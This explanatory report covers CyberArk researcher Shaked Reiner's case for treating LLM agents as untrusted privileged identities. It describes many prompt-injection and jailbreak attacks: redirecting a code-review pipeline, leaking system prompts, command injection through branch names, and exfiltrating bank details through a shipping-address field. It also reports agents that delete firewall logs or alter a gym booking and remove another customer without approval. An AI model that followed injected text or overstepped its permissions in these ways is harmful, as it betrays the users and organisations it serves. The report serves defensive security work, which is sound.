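# Shaked Reiner on securing AI agents as privileged machine identities

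## Why Reiner treats the model as a potential attacker

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, chooses the next step and can trigger real actions. Companies use agents to answer mail, search databases and write code, which requires giving them their own passwords and access. Shaked Reiner, a principal security researcher at CyberArk Labs, argues that attackers can always manipulate the model, so developers should design the rest of the system as if an attacker already controlled it. CyberArk sells identity security and describes agents in that field's terms, as "privileged machine identities".

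Reiner worked in conventional security before he turned to LLMs. In 2021 the security conference HITB listed his fields as vulnerability research, operating systems and malware. CyberArk Labs, the company's research group, studies emerging attack techniques, according to CyberArk's job advert *Senior Malware Researcher*. His dated statements on LLMs run from August 2024 to an August 2025 webinar, CyberArk's *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI*, so the position described here dates from those twelve months. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, bought CyberArk in February 2026, according to The Enterprise AI Show's *Agents Are Identities Too*.

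### An agent and its parts

Reiner (2025), in *Agents Under Attack*, divides an agent into a model, tools, configuration and, in some cases, memory. Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles customer mail. The model reads an incoming message and writes text. Tools are pieces of code that the model can trigger by writing in a set format. One looks up an order, another sends a reply, and another pays a refund. The configuration includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the agent's credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, which prove its identity to other systems. Memory carries facts about a customer from one message to the next.

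The agent's account in the shop's database is a machine identity, meaning that software uses it rather than a person. Such an account is privileged if its misuse could do serious damage, as with an account that can pay refunds.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. For example, a customer who coaxes the mail agent into writing abuse has jailbroken it. Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into the model's input. It is "indirect" when those instructions are in data the agent reads while working, such as an attachment or a web page, so the attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent. Injection is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Many developers try to catch both kinds of attack with guardrails, which are filters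 or policy checks on the model's input and output.

### The argument of "AI Treason"

In *AI Treason*, a post on CyberArk's website, Reiner (2024) argues that in the current state of the technology, "attackers will always be able to jailbreak the model". The damage they can do then depends on what the model can reach. If it can only produce text, the damage is small. A user might get a chatbot to misbehave and publish the result, but little else follows. Reiner calls this a "screenshot attack", a term he borrows from the programmer Simon Willison. If the model can query databases, call other systems or reach other machines on the network, whoever manipulates it can use it to launch further attacks.

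Reiner concludes that designers should "assume breach", an older security practice of building a system as if an attacker already controlled one of its parts, in this case the model. He summarizes this as "LLM == attacker". Nobody should therefore use an LLM as a security boundary, a control that must hold even when everything on the other side of it is hostile. In the shop, a line in the system prompt telling the model to refund only genuine orders would break that rule, because only the model's obedience would stop an attacker from taking the money. A check in the refund tool's own code, comparing each request with the order record, would not depend on the model's obedience. Reiner also advises designers to give the model the least access its task requires, let it act only with the rights of the user it serves, check its output before using it, and isolate any code it runs.

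Reiner has often repeated this view in slightly different words. In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (October 2024), he wrote that LLMs "can be jailbroken almost 100% of the time", and that the useful question is therefore whether the links between the model and other software are vulnerable. In *Catching the enemy within AI*, an article for the trade publication teiss, he restated "AI Treason" nearly point by point but replaced its references to security in general with "identity security", which is closer to what CyberArk sells. He ended his April 2025 post on agents with "Never Trust an LLM" and the demand that "security must be built around them, not within them". By then he had also dropped the qualifier about the current state of the technology and wrote that attackers will always find ways.

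That spring, he and his CyberArk colleague Mark Cherp presented research into how language models work internally at the RSAC 2025 security conference. As SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025) reports, they switched off layers of open models such as Llama 3 one at a time to find which ones a refusal depends on, and compared the models' internal activity during successful and failed jailbreaks. The method could help attackers find weak layers and defenders reinforce them, and the two speakers described the field as a game of cat and mouse. Reiner still advised organisations to "never trust your LLM". In The CyberWire's May podcast *When AI gets a to-do list* (2025), he recommended treating an agent's output like untrusted code.

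### The two figures from 2024

For his first premise, Reiner cited a success rate of nearly 100% that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had reported for jailbreaks of leading models. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tried to make each model comply with 50 harmful requests from a public test set. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, several Llama models and every Claude model they tried, and on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 Turbo.

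"Almost 100% of the time" refers to the share of requests that eventually succeeded, and it is misleading if read as the share of tries. For each request, the researchers allowed an automated search of up to 10,000 steps with up to ten restarts, though one start was usually enough. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 restarts, and the grader also passed some of its answers that were not real successes. Without any search, the researchers' standard prompt worked on 28% of the requests against GPT-4 Turbo and none against GPT-4o. The experiment supports the claim that an attacker who adapted to each model and kept trying nearly always succeeded, which is enough for Reiner's argument.

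A larger gap is that the experiment did not test whether a stranger's document can make an agent misuse its tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues asked chat models for harmful text, which Reiner himself classes as a screenshot attack, and they caution that even a perfect score does not guarantee that the text would be useful to an attacker. In 2024, Reiner extrapolated from jailbreaks to answer the question about agents.

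His second figure, which does concern tools, is that 31% of "targeted code bases" had remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The number comes from *LLM4Shell*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference (Liu and Li, 2024). Liu and Li tested 51 applications and broke into 17. Sixteen of those, or 31% of the 51 tested, allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attack on its database. In 14 of the 16 they could open a remote command session, and in four of those they could take full administrator control.

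The 51 applications were chosen because they were likely to be vulnerable. The full paper, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), explains that the team first scanned the source code of 11 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build LLM applications, for functions that pass a model's output on to be run as code. They then searched code-hosting sites and app markets for applications likely to use those functions, and attacked what they found. The 31% success rate therefore doesn't show what share of all LLM applications have such a flaw, and Reiner's shorter wording for teiss, "examined code bases", leaves out how the applications were selected. The study is still a strong illustration of his second premise. The flaws lay in ordinary software that ran whatever code the model wrote, with too little checking or none, and attackers could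 use them to take control of a server by manipulating the model.

### Tests on agents, defences and filters

Direct evidence on agents came in 2025 from a public contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) records about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make agents running on 22 models violate a stated policy. More than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the same arena, Andy Zou gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats and adds that every agent was broken. The paper also reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. Its overall average of 12.7% is far above 3.4%, so these percentages must have been calculated on a different basis and are best used only to compare the two routes. That comparison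 matters for Reiner's case because the indirect route is the one agents open up. On a benchmark drawn from the contest, ten queries raised the success rate to nearly 100% for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which tested only indirect injection and set a harder task. Participants had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and also give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent sorting mail had to mark an urgent contract message as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025 or earlier and their makers have since released newer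 ones, so the figures are no guide to any particular product on sale now.

The contest favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even so, the number of successful attacks on each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, and participants kept finding attacks that worked even against the most resistant models.

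Adding a defence to the model may not close the gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. For two defences that reword the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of known attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four stand-alone detectors let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in the wider study, collectively succeeded every time.

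These are worst cases by design. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the automated tests of detectors, they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tests how well filters stop such attackers and how often they block harmless prompts by mistake. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which now owns CyberArk and sells products for protecting AI systems. Before March 2025, the team compared the built-in guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms, using the same underlying model on each and setting every filter to its strictest level. The attacks were 123 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, all of which had worked before. The input filters stopped 53%, 91% and 92% of them. The same filters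 wrongly flagged 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

The platform with the most false alarms caught only two more attacks than the one with six false alarms. Most of its false alarms were on mathematics questions, so a shop would see a different rate from a tutoring service. The filters on the model's answers caught two responses at most, but Unit 42 points out that the model had often already refused, which left them nothing to catch. The attacks were also old and public, and the defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues had looked good against attacks of that kind too.

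### Whether "always" has to be true

None of this proves that attackers will always succeed. Each study reports attacks that worked on particular models under particular rules, and these results don't rule out a defence that nobody has invented yet. Models have also become harder to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed on the older model. Even so, a reader could fairly ask whether the premise is going out of date, since attacks were reported in 2024 to work on every leading model for every request, while only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the best model in the 2026 contest.

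Part of that apparent progress comes from measuring the share of single attempts that succeed instead of the share of requests eventually broken. More capable models are also not automatically more resistant. Across the contest, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack rate was weak and statistically insignificant, and how the maker trained the model seemed to matter more.

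In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and two security organisations share Reiner's conclusion that the model should be treated as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. They are more careful than Reiner with the premise that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model, which they present as a conjecture. Their design does not depend on it, because they want the surrounding system to block a forbidden action whether it stems from an attacker, an error or a flaw in the model's aims.

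The same weaker claim can support Reiner's conclusion. A designer needs good reason to think the model will hold before using it as a security boundary, and a low failure rate per attempt is not enough when the attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, it is about 39%. Barring a bug, a database permission blocks a forbidden request every time, however often the attacker repeats it. The security firm Snyk reports that Anthropic regards an attack success rate of around 1% as a meaningful risk for browser agents at scale.

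The retry calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and the contest data show where that assumption fails. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 target behaviours. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each with a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have failed to induce about seven of the behaviours. They failed to induce 24. Uneven effort probably explains some of the difference, since people chose their own targets, but some actions also seem much harder to induce than others. The calculation overstates the risk for those actions and understates it for the easier ones.

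A defender can also make retrying harder, for example by blocking a sender after a suspicious message. That works only if someone notices the failures, and with indirect injection the next attempt may come from a different sender or web page. The shop that installs the mail agent has no list showing whether paying a false refund is a hard action or a soft one, but the attacker can find out by trying.

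## Mapping what an attacker could do through an agent

Developers who assume that an attacker controls the model need to work out what that attacker could do. Security engineers call this threat modelling, which means asking in advance who might attack a system, how, and what damage would follow. Reiner does this for agents in his April 2025 post *Agents Under Attack*, using an example system that reviews and repairs a company's code. The system meets both parts of his definition of an agent, since the model's decisions affect which code runs next and the model can trigger code itself.

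### The code review system

The system checks all of a company's repositories on the hosting site GitHub for changes at regular intervals. A repository stores a program's code and its history. When the system finds changes, it runs four agents in a fixed order.

The code review agent receives the company's coding policies and the changed code. It lists every problem it finds and decides whether the code needs another round of review. The analysis agent then receives the repositories with their lists of problems, and chooses which repository to repair and which problems matter most. The developer agent uses that selection to rewrite the code to follow the policies without changing what it does. Finally, the commit agent saves the new code on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code.

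The system's configuration includes its GitHub access tokens, its tools are the Git operations, and Reiner doesn't describe any memory. He divides the work among four agents partly so that each can have its own permissions. The commit agent needs write access to every repository the company owns.

### Two ways in

An agent is ordinary software on a server, so attackers can attack it like any other program. Someone who breaks into the server can steal the GitHub tokens or rewrite the agent's code so that it ignores the model. Someone who tampers with the supply chain, meaning the code and components before they reach the server, can also alter the system prompts or replace the model. Reiner covers these attacks quickly because they are not new.

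The other way in is through text that reaches the model's input, which here is mainly code that many people can write. Every text attack in the post starts with instructions that someone has put in code. The attacker needs neither server access nor the agents' credentials.

Two of the attacks exploit decisions that the review agent is supposed to make. Its verdict determines whether the workflow continues, so an attacker can open a pull request containing text that makes the agent report no problems, and insecure code gets past the company's security check. The agent also decides whether to review the code again, and text that makes it always request another round uses up the system's quota of expensive model calls. A cap on the number of rounds prevents the endless loop, but Reiner points out that the attacker may still stop the system from committing any repairs.

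Secrets can leak because the model's input contains more than the code. The attacker plants a file with an obvious flaw, so that the workflow runs to the end, and adds a request to copy the agent's instructions into the fix. The developer agent then writes its system prompt into a code comment, which makes later attacks easier to design. If a developer has put a password or token in the same input, the attacker can extract that too.

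Command execution depends on an old programming mistake. The commit agent creates its branch with a command line, and the program inserts the model's branch name into that command without checking it. If the attacker gets the model to add a second command to the name, the server runs that too. An attacker who began with a comment in a file then has access to the machine that holds the tokens.

An attacker can also use one agent to manipulate the next. In Reiner's system, outsiders can write only to the review agent's input, but its output becomes the analysis agent's input, so an attacker's instruction can reach both. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on six agents that analyse financial documents, and 31% succeeded. The paper used models from 2024 and reported the worst result among three for each type of attack, so the rate for current systems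 is probably lower.

### From the documentation to the product

Reiner's most important case combines this relay with the commit agent's broad permissions. Suppose an attacker has permission to edit only the company's documentation, while the commit agent can also change the product's code. The attacker adds a file to the documentation repository with an instruction meant for the analysis agent. The review agent reads the file and passes the instruction on with its findings, and the analysis agent names the product's repository as the one to repair. The developer and commit agents then do their usual work on the repository the attacker chose.

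No permission check fails, because the attacker has the right to edit the documentation and the commit agent has the right to write to the product. The commit agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into misusing it. The attack works because the design lets one agent write everywhere and lets the model's text alone determine where it writes. Splitting the work among four agents doesn't help, because the analysis agent can direct the commit agent without having write access itself.

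Reiner leaves open how much damage would follow. He shows how an attacker could redirect the repair, but writes only that a further injection could "potentially" let the attacker control its content. The system opens a pull request but does not merge it, so a person or another program still has to accept the change. A busy reviewer may be inclined to trust the change because it comes from the company's own code checker.

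The same weakness turned up in July 2026 in Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had recently launched. The product lets teams automate work on their repositories by writing instructions in plain language. Levi, who works for the agent security company Noma, describes an attack on it in *GitLost*. The agent in his test read issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public repository. It could also read the organisation's private repositories and post comments. Levi posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

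Levi used test repositories, and the attack works only if a team has given the agent access across repositories. His agent disclosed data, while Reiner's agent changed code, but both had wider access than the person whose text they were reading. An agent's extra access may also come from an employee. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text on Microsoft's development platform can lead a coding agent to use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

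### Drawing up the map

Reiner organizes his post by type of attack, but his examples imply a procedure for mapping what an attacker could do through an agent. The shop's mail agent, which looks up orders, sends replies and pays refunds, is simple enough to illustrate the steps.

1. List everything that reaches the model's input. For the mail agent, that means messages, attachments, the order records it looks up, its memory, the system prompt and the descriptions of its tools.
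2. Next to each input, write down who can change it. Customers write the messages, but they may also fill in a delivery note when they order. In that case the order record contains a stranger's text, even though it comes from the shop's own database.
3. List every tool and the credential it uses, with everything that the credential permits. If the lookup tool uses an account that can also edit orders, the list should show that.
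4. List every decision that depends on what the model writes, such as whose order to open, where to send the reply, and whether to pay a refund.
5. Trace each path from an input that a stranger can change to an action or decision that could do damage. One path runs from the delivery note through the lookup tool to a refund. Another runs from an attachment to a reply that contains someone else's address.

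In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025), security researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, describe a dangerous three-step path they call the "universal antipattern". Untrusted input enters a system, something open to manipulation (such as an LLM) processes it, and the result goes to a tool. Their rule for tracing such paths is "once tainted, always untrusted", which means that after a model has read a stranger's text, a developer should treat everything it writes as if the stranger had written it. Under that rule, the analysis agent's choice of repository counts as the attacker's choice, even though the attacker never wrote to that agent directly.

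The antipattern is quicker to apply than Reiner's list of attacks and covers most of them. It fits less well when the damage comes from something the system fails to do. If the review agent wrongly reports that the code is fine, the code isn't repaired, and a developer who looked only for dangerous tool calls would miss the attack. The fourth step therefore lists decisions separately from tools.

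### How far the demonstration goes

Reiner designed the system he attacked, and he doesn't say which model it used or how many tries each attack took. His post shows that such paths can exist, but not how often an attacker would succeed. The public contests are better evidence for that.

A test by IBM researchers on a real product makes Reiner's attack paths more credible. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes their 2025 attack on a proprietary GitHub assistant that read bug reports, located the fault and proposed a repair. They grouped attackers by what they could write, with contributors able only to open issues and owners also able to change code. Contributors could corrupt the proposed repair because the assistant often relied on the issue when it contradicted the code. They could also run commands on the assistant's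 server, where the team found it could access stored copies of other repositories.

A developer had to tag an issue before the assistant would act on it, and the assistant's makers regarded the tag as consent to whatever followed. But Eykholt and colleagues could hide instructions in an issue's formatting, so the developer saw blank space where the assistant received text. A human approval step on the map therefore blocks an attack path only if the person can see the text the model receives.

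Some mapped attack paths will fail in practice. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent retrieved documents, another approved tasks and a third carried them out. They put a forged approval into a retrieved document and switched off the independent authorization checks. In three runs, none of the 24 unsafe tasks went through. The approving agent treated the forgery as suspicious, but it also blocked 59% of the legitimate tasks, so the attack still disrupted the work.

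The researchers then replaced the approving agent with a routine that forged approvals, and every unsafe task went through. The set-up guaranteed that result because the attack no longer had to fool a model. This test is still more relevant to a developer who assumes breach, because it shows what the rest of the system would let a hostile component do.

One failed attack is also weak evidence that a path is closed. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes tests in which the coding assistant Cursor refused to run a suspicious command it found in an issue. The testers then hid the command in a software package and opened a pull request that added the package as a dependency. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed the package and ran the testers' code.

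### What a map can miss

Listing an agent's inputs and tools is easier than finding the connections between them. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave an automated auditor the source code of 12 open-source agent projects with 72 known vulnerabilities. It found 72% of the attack paths, but only 59% of the 13 that began in outside data, such as a retrieved document. When it missed a path, it had often failed to connect an input to a dangerous action. The auditor ran on an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, so current tools may do better.

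One of the 72 vulnerabilities was in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. One of its functions added the user's GitHub credentials to any repository address the model supplied, even if the address pointed to a stranger's server, which would then receive the credentials. OpenAI's Codex, which Liang and colleagues tested for comparison, opened the file containing this function but didn't report the danger. A person working from a list of tools could easily miss it too.

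Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as the descriptions of an agent's tools. *Is your AI safe?* (Ashkenazi, 2025), a post by one of Reiner's colleagues at CyberArk, examines the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, including tools on other people's servers. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use, so whoever runs the server can put instructions there. They can also change the tools after the developer has checked them, which makes the map out of date. For each of 13 threats, Ashkenazi lists the conditions an attack needs, such as a user who has permanently approved a tool that reads files. These lists, which Reiner's post lacks, are useful because a developer can often remove one of the conditions.

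Tools can also do more than their names suggest. NVIDIA's red team warns in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that an attacker can use a file-writing tool to run code. The attacker only has to get the agent to write to a settings or start-up file that another program later executes.

Reiner notes that an injection in memory can persist from one run to the next and become harder to detect. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes the same problem in shared databases, where one poisoned document can affect many users. In the shop, a message might get the agent to save a false note that a customer is entitled to refunds. The customer's next message could be harmless, so a developer who traced only that message would find nothing wrong. The map should therefore show memory twice, as something the model can write to and as an input it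 reads later.

Tracing every path is practical only if the system's steps are reasonably fixed. According to NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, developers can list all the paths through a workflow that never loops back, even if it branches. When an agent freely chooses its next step, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Reiner's system is relatively easy to map because its agents run in a set order, although the review step can repeat. For an agent like Cursor, a developer can skip the tracing and assume that a stranger's text may reach any tool the agent has. The developer then reduces the risk by giving the agent fewer tools and weaker credentials.

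## Giving an agent an identity and only the access its task needs

If a stranger's text may reach any of an agent's tools, the damage it can do depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do. Companies already manage accounts for other software, and CyberArk argues they should manage agents the same way, as "privileged machine identities".

### Where the phrase comes from

Venu Shastri, who directs product marketing for AI at CyberArk, set out the phrase in *Securing AI agents* (October 2025). Neither "AI Treason" nor *Agents Under Attack* uses it. Reiner contributed several of the controls and the premise that nobody can trust the model. To counter the attack that turns a documentation file into a change to the product, he recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. He lists vaulted credentials and zero standing privileges separately,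 under conventional attacks on the agent's server. A vault is a protected store that releases a password or key only when a program needs it. With zero standing privileges, an agent gets "just-in-time" access when a task starts and loses it when the task ends.

Lavi Lazarovitz, who heads CyberArk Labs, describes an agent as both a machine identity and a human one. In the CyberArk podcast *Why agentic AI is changing the security risk equation* (2025), he explains that an agent needs credentials around the clock like other software, but may also work inside a person's browser with that person's permissions. Protecting credentials doesn't help in that case, because the agent already has the person's access. He wants companies to add the session controls they use on human administrators.

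CyberArk sells these controls, and Lazarovitz used the podcast to present Secure AI Agents, a product due the following month that puts a gateway between agents and the systems they use. Shastri supports the case for such controls with CyberArk's own survey, which found that 68% of organisations lack identity security controls for their AI systems and 88% count only human accounts as privileged. Shastri also cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to every human one, but that includes software accounts of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agents there are.

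Government agencies, which have no products to sell, recommend similar controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The agencies are stricter than CyberArk about how much access an agent should have. Shastri writes that agents need elevated access to deliver their true value, while the agencies tell organisations never to grant broad access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop should reconsider whether to let its mail agent pay refunds at all.

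### An owner and an account

The work starts with a register of agents. The mail agent's entry would give its purpose, the systems it may use and the staff member responsible for it. If an agent has no owner, its account can easily stay open long after anyone needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing access to any agent or key missing from the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents running.

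An agent can use its own account or the rights of the person it serves. In 2024, Reiner advised developers to limit the model by making it "impersonate the end user". If a customer asks the mail agent about an order, the database applies the customer's rights and returns only that customer's orders. A customer who manipulates the model gets no extra access, because the model can reach only what the customer could already see.

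NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards institute, warns against impersonation, where an agent uses a person's account. The company then can't tell from its records whether the person or the agent acted, and the agent gets all of that person's access, however small its task. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

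Reiner wants to limit what the agent can do, and NIST also wants to know afterwards who did it. To achieve both, a system can have the agent sign in with its own account and present proof that a particular user has delegated the task. The system then allows an action only if the user's rights and the agent's own limits both permit it, and it records both names. NIST points out that existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 already support this kind of delegation. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password.

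Some agents have no user to impersonate. Reiner's own code review system runs on a schedule, not at a user's request, so his 2024 advice doesn't directly fit his 2025 example. The nearest equivalent would be to limit each run to the rights of whoever wrote the code under review. An attacker with access only to the documentation then couldn't have changed anything else.

### The invoice tool

Developers should also remove any tool the task doesn't need, as a demonstration by CyberArk Labs shows. Lazarovitz's team examined an agent at a financial service, which he didn't name because the team was still disclosing the flaw. Vendors could use the agent to list recent orders or create invoices. The attacker placed a small order with instructions in the shipping address field, which the service stored in its database. When the vendor later asked for recent orders, the model read the address and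 followed the instructions. It used the invoice tool to fetch the vendor's balance and bank details, add them to an invoice and send it to the attacker.

Lazarovitz says the attack succeeded because the service didn't filter the address field and because the agent had access to the invoice tool when it only needed to list orders. In a later CyberArk post, *Will AI agents 'get real' in 2026?*, Harvey (2026) also blames the unneeded access.

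Lazarovitz says vendors also used the agent to create invoices, though, so the service couldn't delete the tool. Instead, ordinary code would have to choose which tools to provide for each request before the model reads any order. For example, the service could put the two jobs behind separate buttons, each starting an agent with only the tool for that job. Impersonation probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, since a vendor is normally entitled to see their own bank details.

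### Scope, lifetime and the secret itself

Each remaining tool needs a credential. An API key is a string of characters that one program uses to sign in to another. According to NIST, it gives broad access to everything the service offers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and time the task needs. In the shop, the lookup tool's credential could let it read one customer's orders but change nothing. The refund tool's credential could let it refund no more than the price of one order.

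Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use them. Fletcher (2026), an incident responder at CyberArk, describes in *Why reducing AI risk starts with treating agents as identities* an attacker who takes session tokens from a developer's computer and uses them to call a company's AI service directly, reaching the data its agent can read. Fletcher calls this "an identity and privilege failure", which fits this scenario because the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model. A token that expired with the developer's task would be of little use to the thief. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a two-minute task with a standard 15-minute token, where a stolen copy would still work for 13 minutes after the task ended.

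The credential should also stay out of the model's input, where an attacker could extract it. The model can call a tool, and a separate program can add the credential to the request. Lazarovitz recommends doing this through the Model Context Protocol, which also lets the program supply the credential only while the agent is using it. The program must check where each request is going, or, like AutoGPT, it could send the credential to a stranger's server. Even if the credential is hidden, a manipulated model can still use the tool that depends on it.

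When the task ends, the system should withdraw the agent's access, and when the agent is no longer needed, its owner should close the account. Harvey calls identity the "kill switch" for AI systems because a company can revoke what gives an agent power, even though it can't reason with the agent. Revocation works only if the systems the agent calls check its permissions every time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit outdated permissions if a system checks them only at start-up. Revoking access also doesn't recover a refund the agent has already paid.

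### An illustrative calculation

This invented example shows how much a token's scope and lifetime each contribute to exposure. A company has 200 repositories, and its code agent holds a standing token for all of them. If stolen, the token would give access for 200 × 720 = 144,000 repository-hours over a 720-hour month. The agent runs 300 times a month for ten minutes each, or 50 hours in total. If each run gets its own token, limited to one repository and those ten minutes, exposure falls to 50 repository-hours.

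| Token | Repository-hours exposed per month | Repositories an injection can reach during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, all repositories | 144,000 | 200 |
| One run, all repositories | 10,000 | 200 |
| One run, one repository | 50 | 1 |

Shortening the token's lifetime alone reduces exposure to theft by a factor of about 14. It doesn't limit an injection during a live run, because the token is valid while the agent is working, so the agent could still write to all 200 repositories. Narrowing the scope limits the agent to one repository and reduces exposure to theft by a further factor of 200.

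The measure is crude because it counts the documentation and the main product equally and doesn't estimate how likely a theft is. The result also depends on what chooses the repository each token gives access to. If the model chooses it, an attacker who controls the model can get the system to issue a valid ten-minute token for the product. In Reiner's system the analysis agent chooses the repository, so short-lived, narrow tokens alone would not have stopped his attack from the documentation.

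Fixed code should instead identify the repository from the change that started the run. This follows Reiner's advice to use "traditional, rule-based logic" for decisions wherever possible. But the model can then no longer compare repositories and choose the most urgent repair. The program that issues the tokens still needs authority over all 200 repositories, so it must run somewhere the agent can't reach.

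### When an honest user has powerful access

Impersonation limits what a user who attacks the agent can do, but it protects an honest user much less when their agent reads a stranger's text. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to summarise new bug reports, and a stranger has put an injection in one of them. The agent then follows the stranger's instructions with the administrator's rights, which makes it a confused deputy. The shipping-address attack worked the same way.

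An agent with its own account can be a confused deputy too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent's actions and look legitimate.

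One approach is to divide the agent so that the part that reads strangers' text can't act on it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. Separating the agents' access to tools reduced the success rate to 0.31%, or about two attacks. Requiring the agents to communicate in a fixed data format reduced it to 14% when used alone. No attacks succeeded with both measures in place. However, the attacks were selected because they beat the undivided agent, and an attacker who adapted to the division might succeed more often, as attackers did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

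In Reiner's system, the attack spread through messages between agents, so separating agents helps only if it limits what those messages can carry. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which an "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material and passes only compact hints to a "Safe Agent", which has the privileges. On three benchmarks, the design substantially reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness. Developers can adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. The paper offers no formal guarantee and acknowledges that stronger attacks might succeed.

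### Harm through permitted actions

Least privilege can't prevent every misuse of the access a task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Narrower access would prevent this particular misuse, and the agencies advise isolating agents so that they can't write to logs.

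Access can also cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user had not explicitly approved this. The booking system would have refused the removal if it had checked whose place the agent was changing.

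Refunds are harder to control through permissions. The mail agent needs to pay them, and limiting its credential to one order doesn't stop it from paying a false claim on that order. The shop could ask staff to approve each payment, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" by habit. Approval is more useful if the shop reserves it for large or unusual payments.

### Tasks that are hard to predict

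Least privilege is easiest to apply when a developer knows what the agent will do. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

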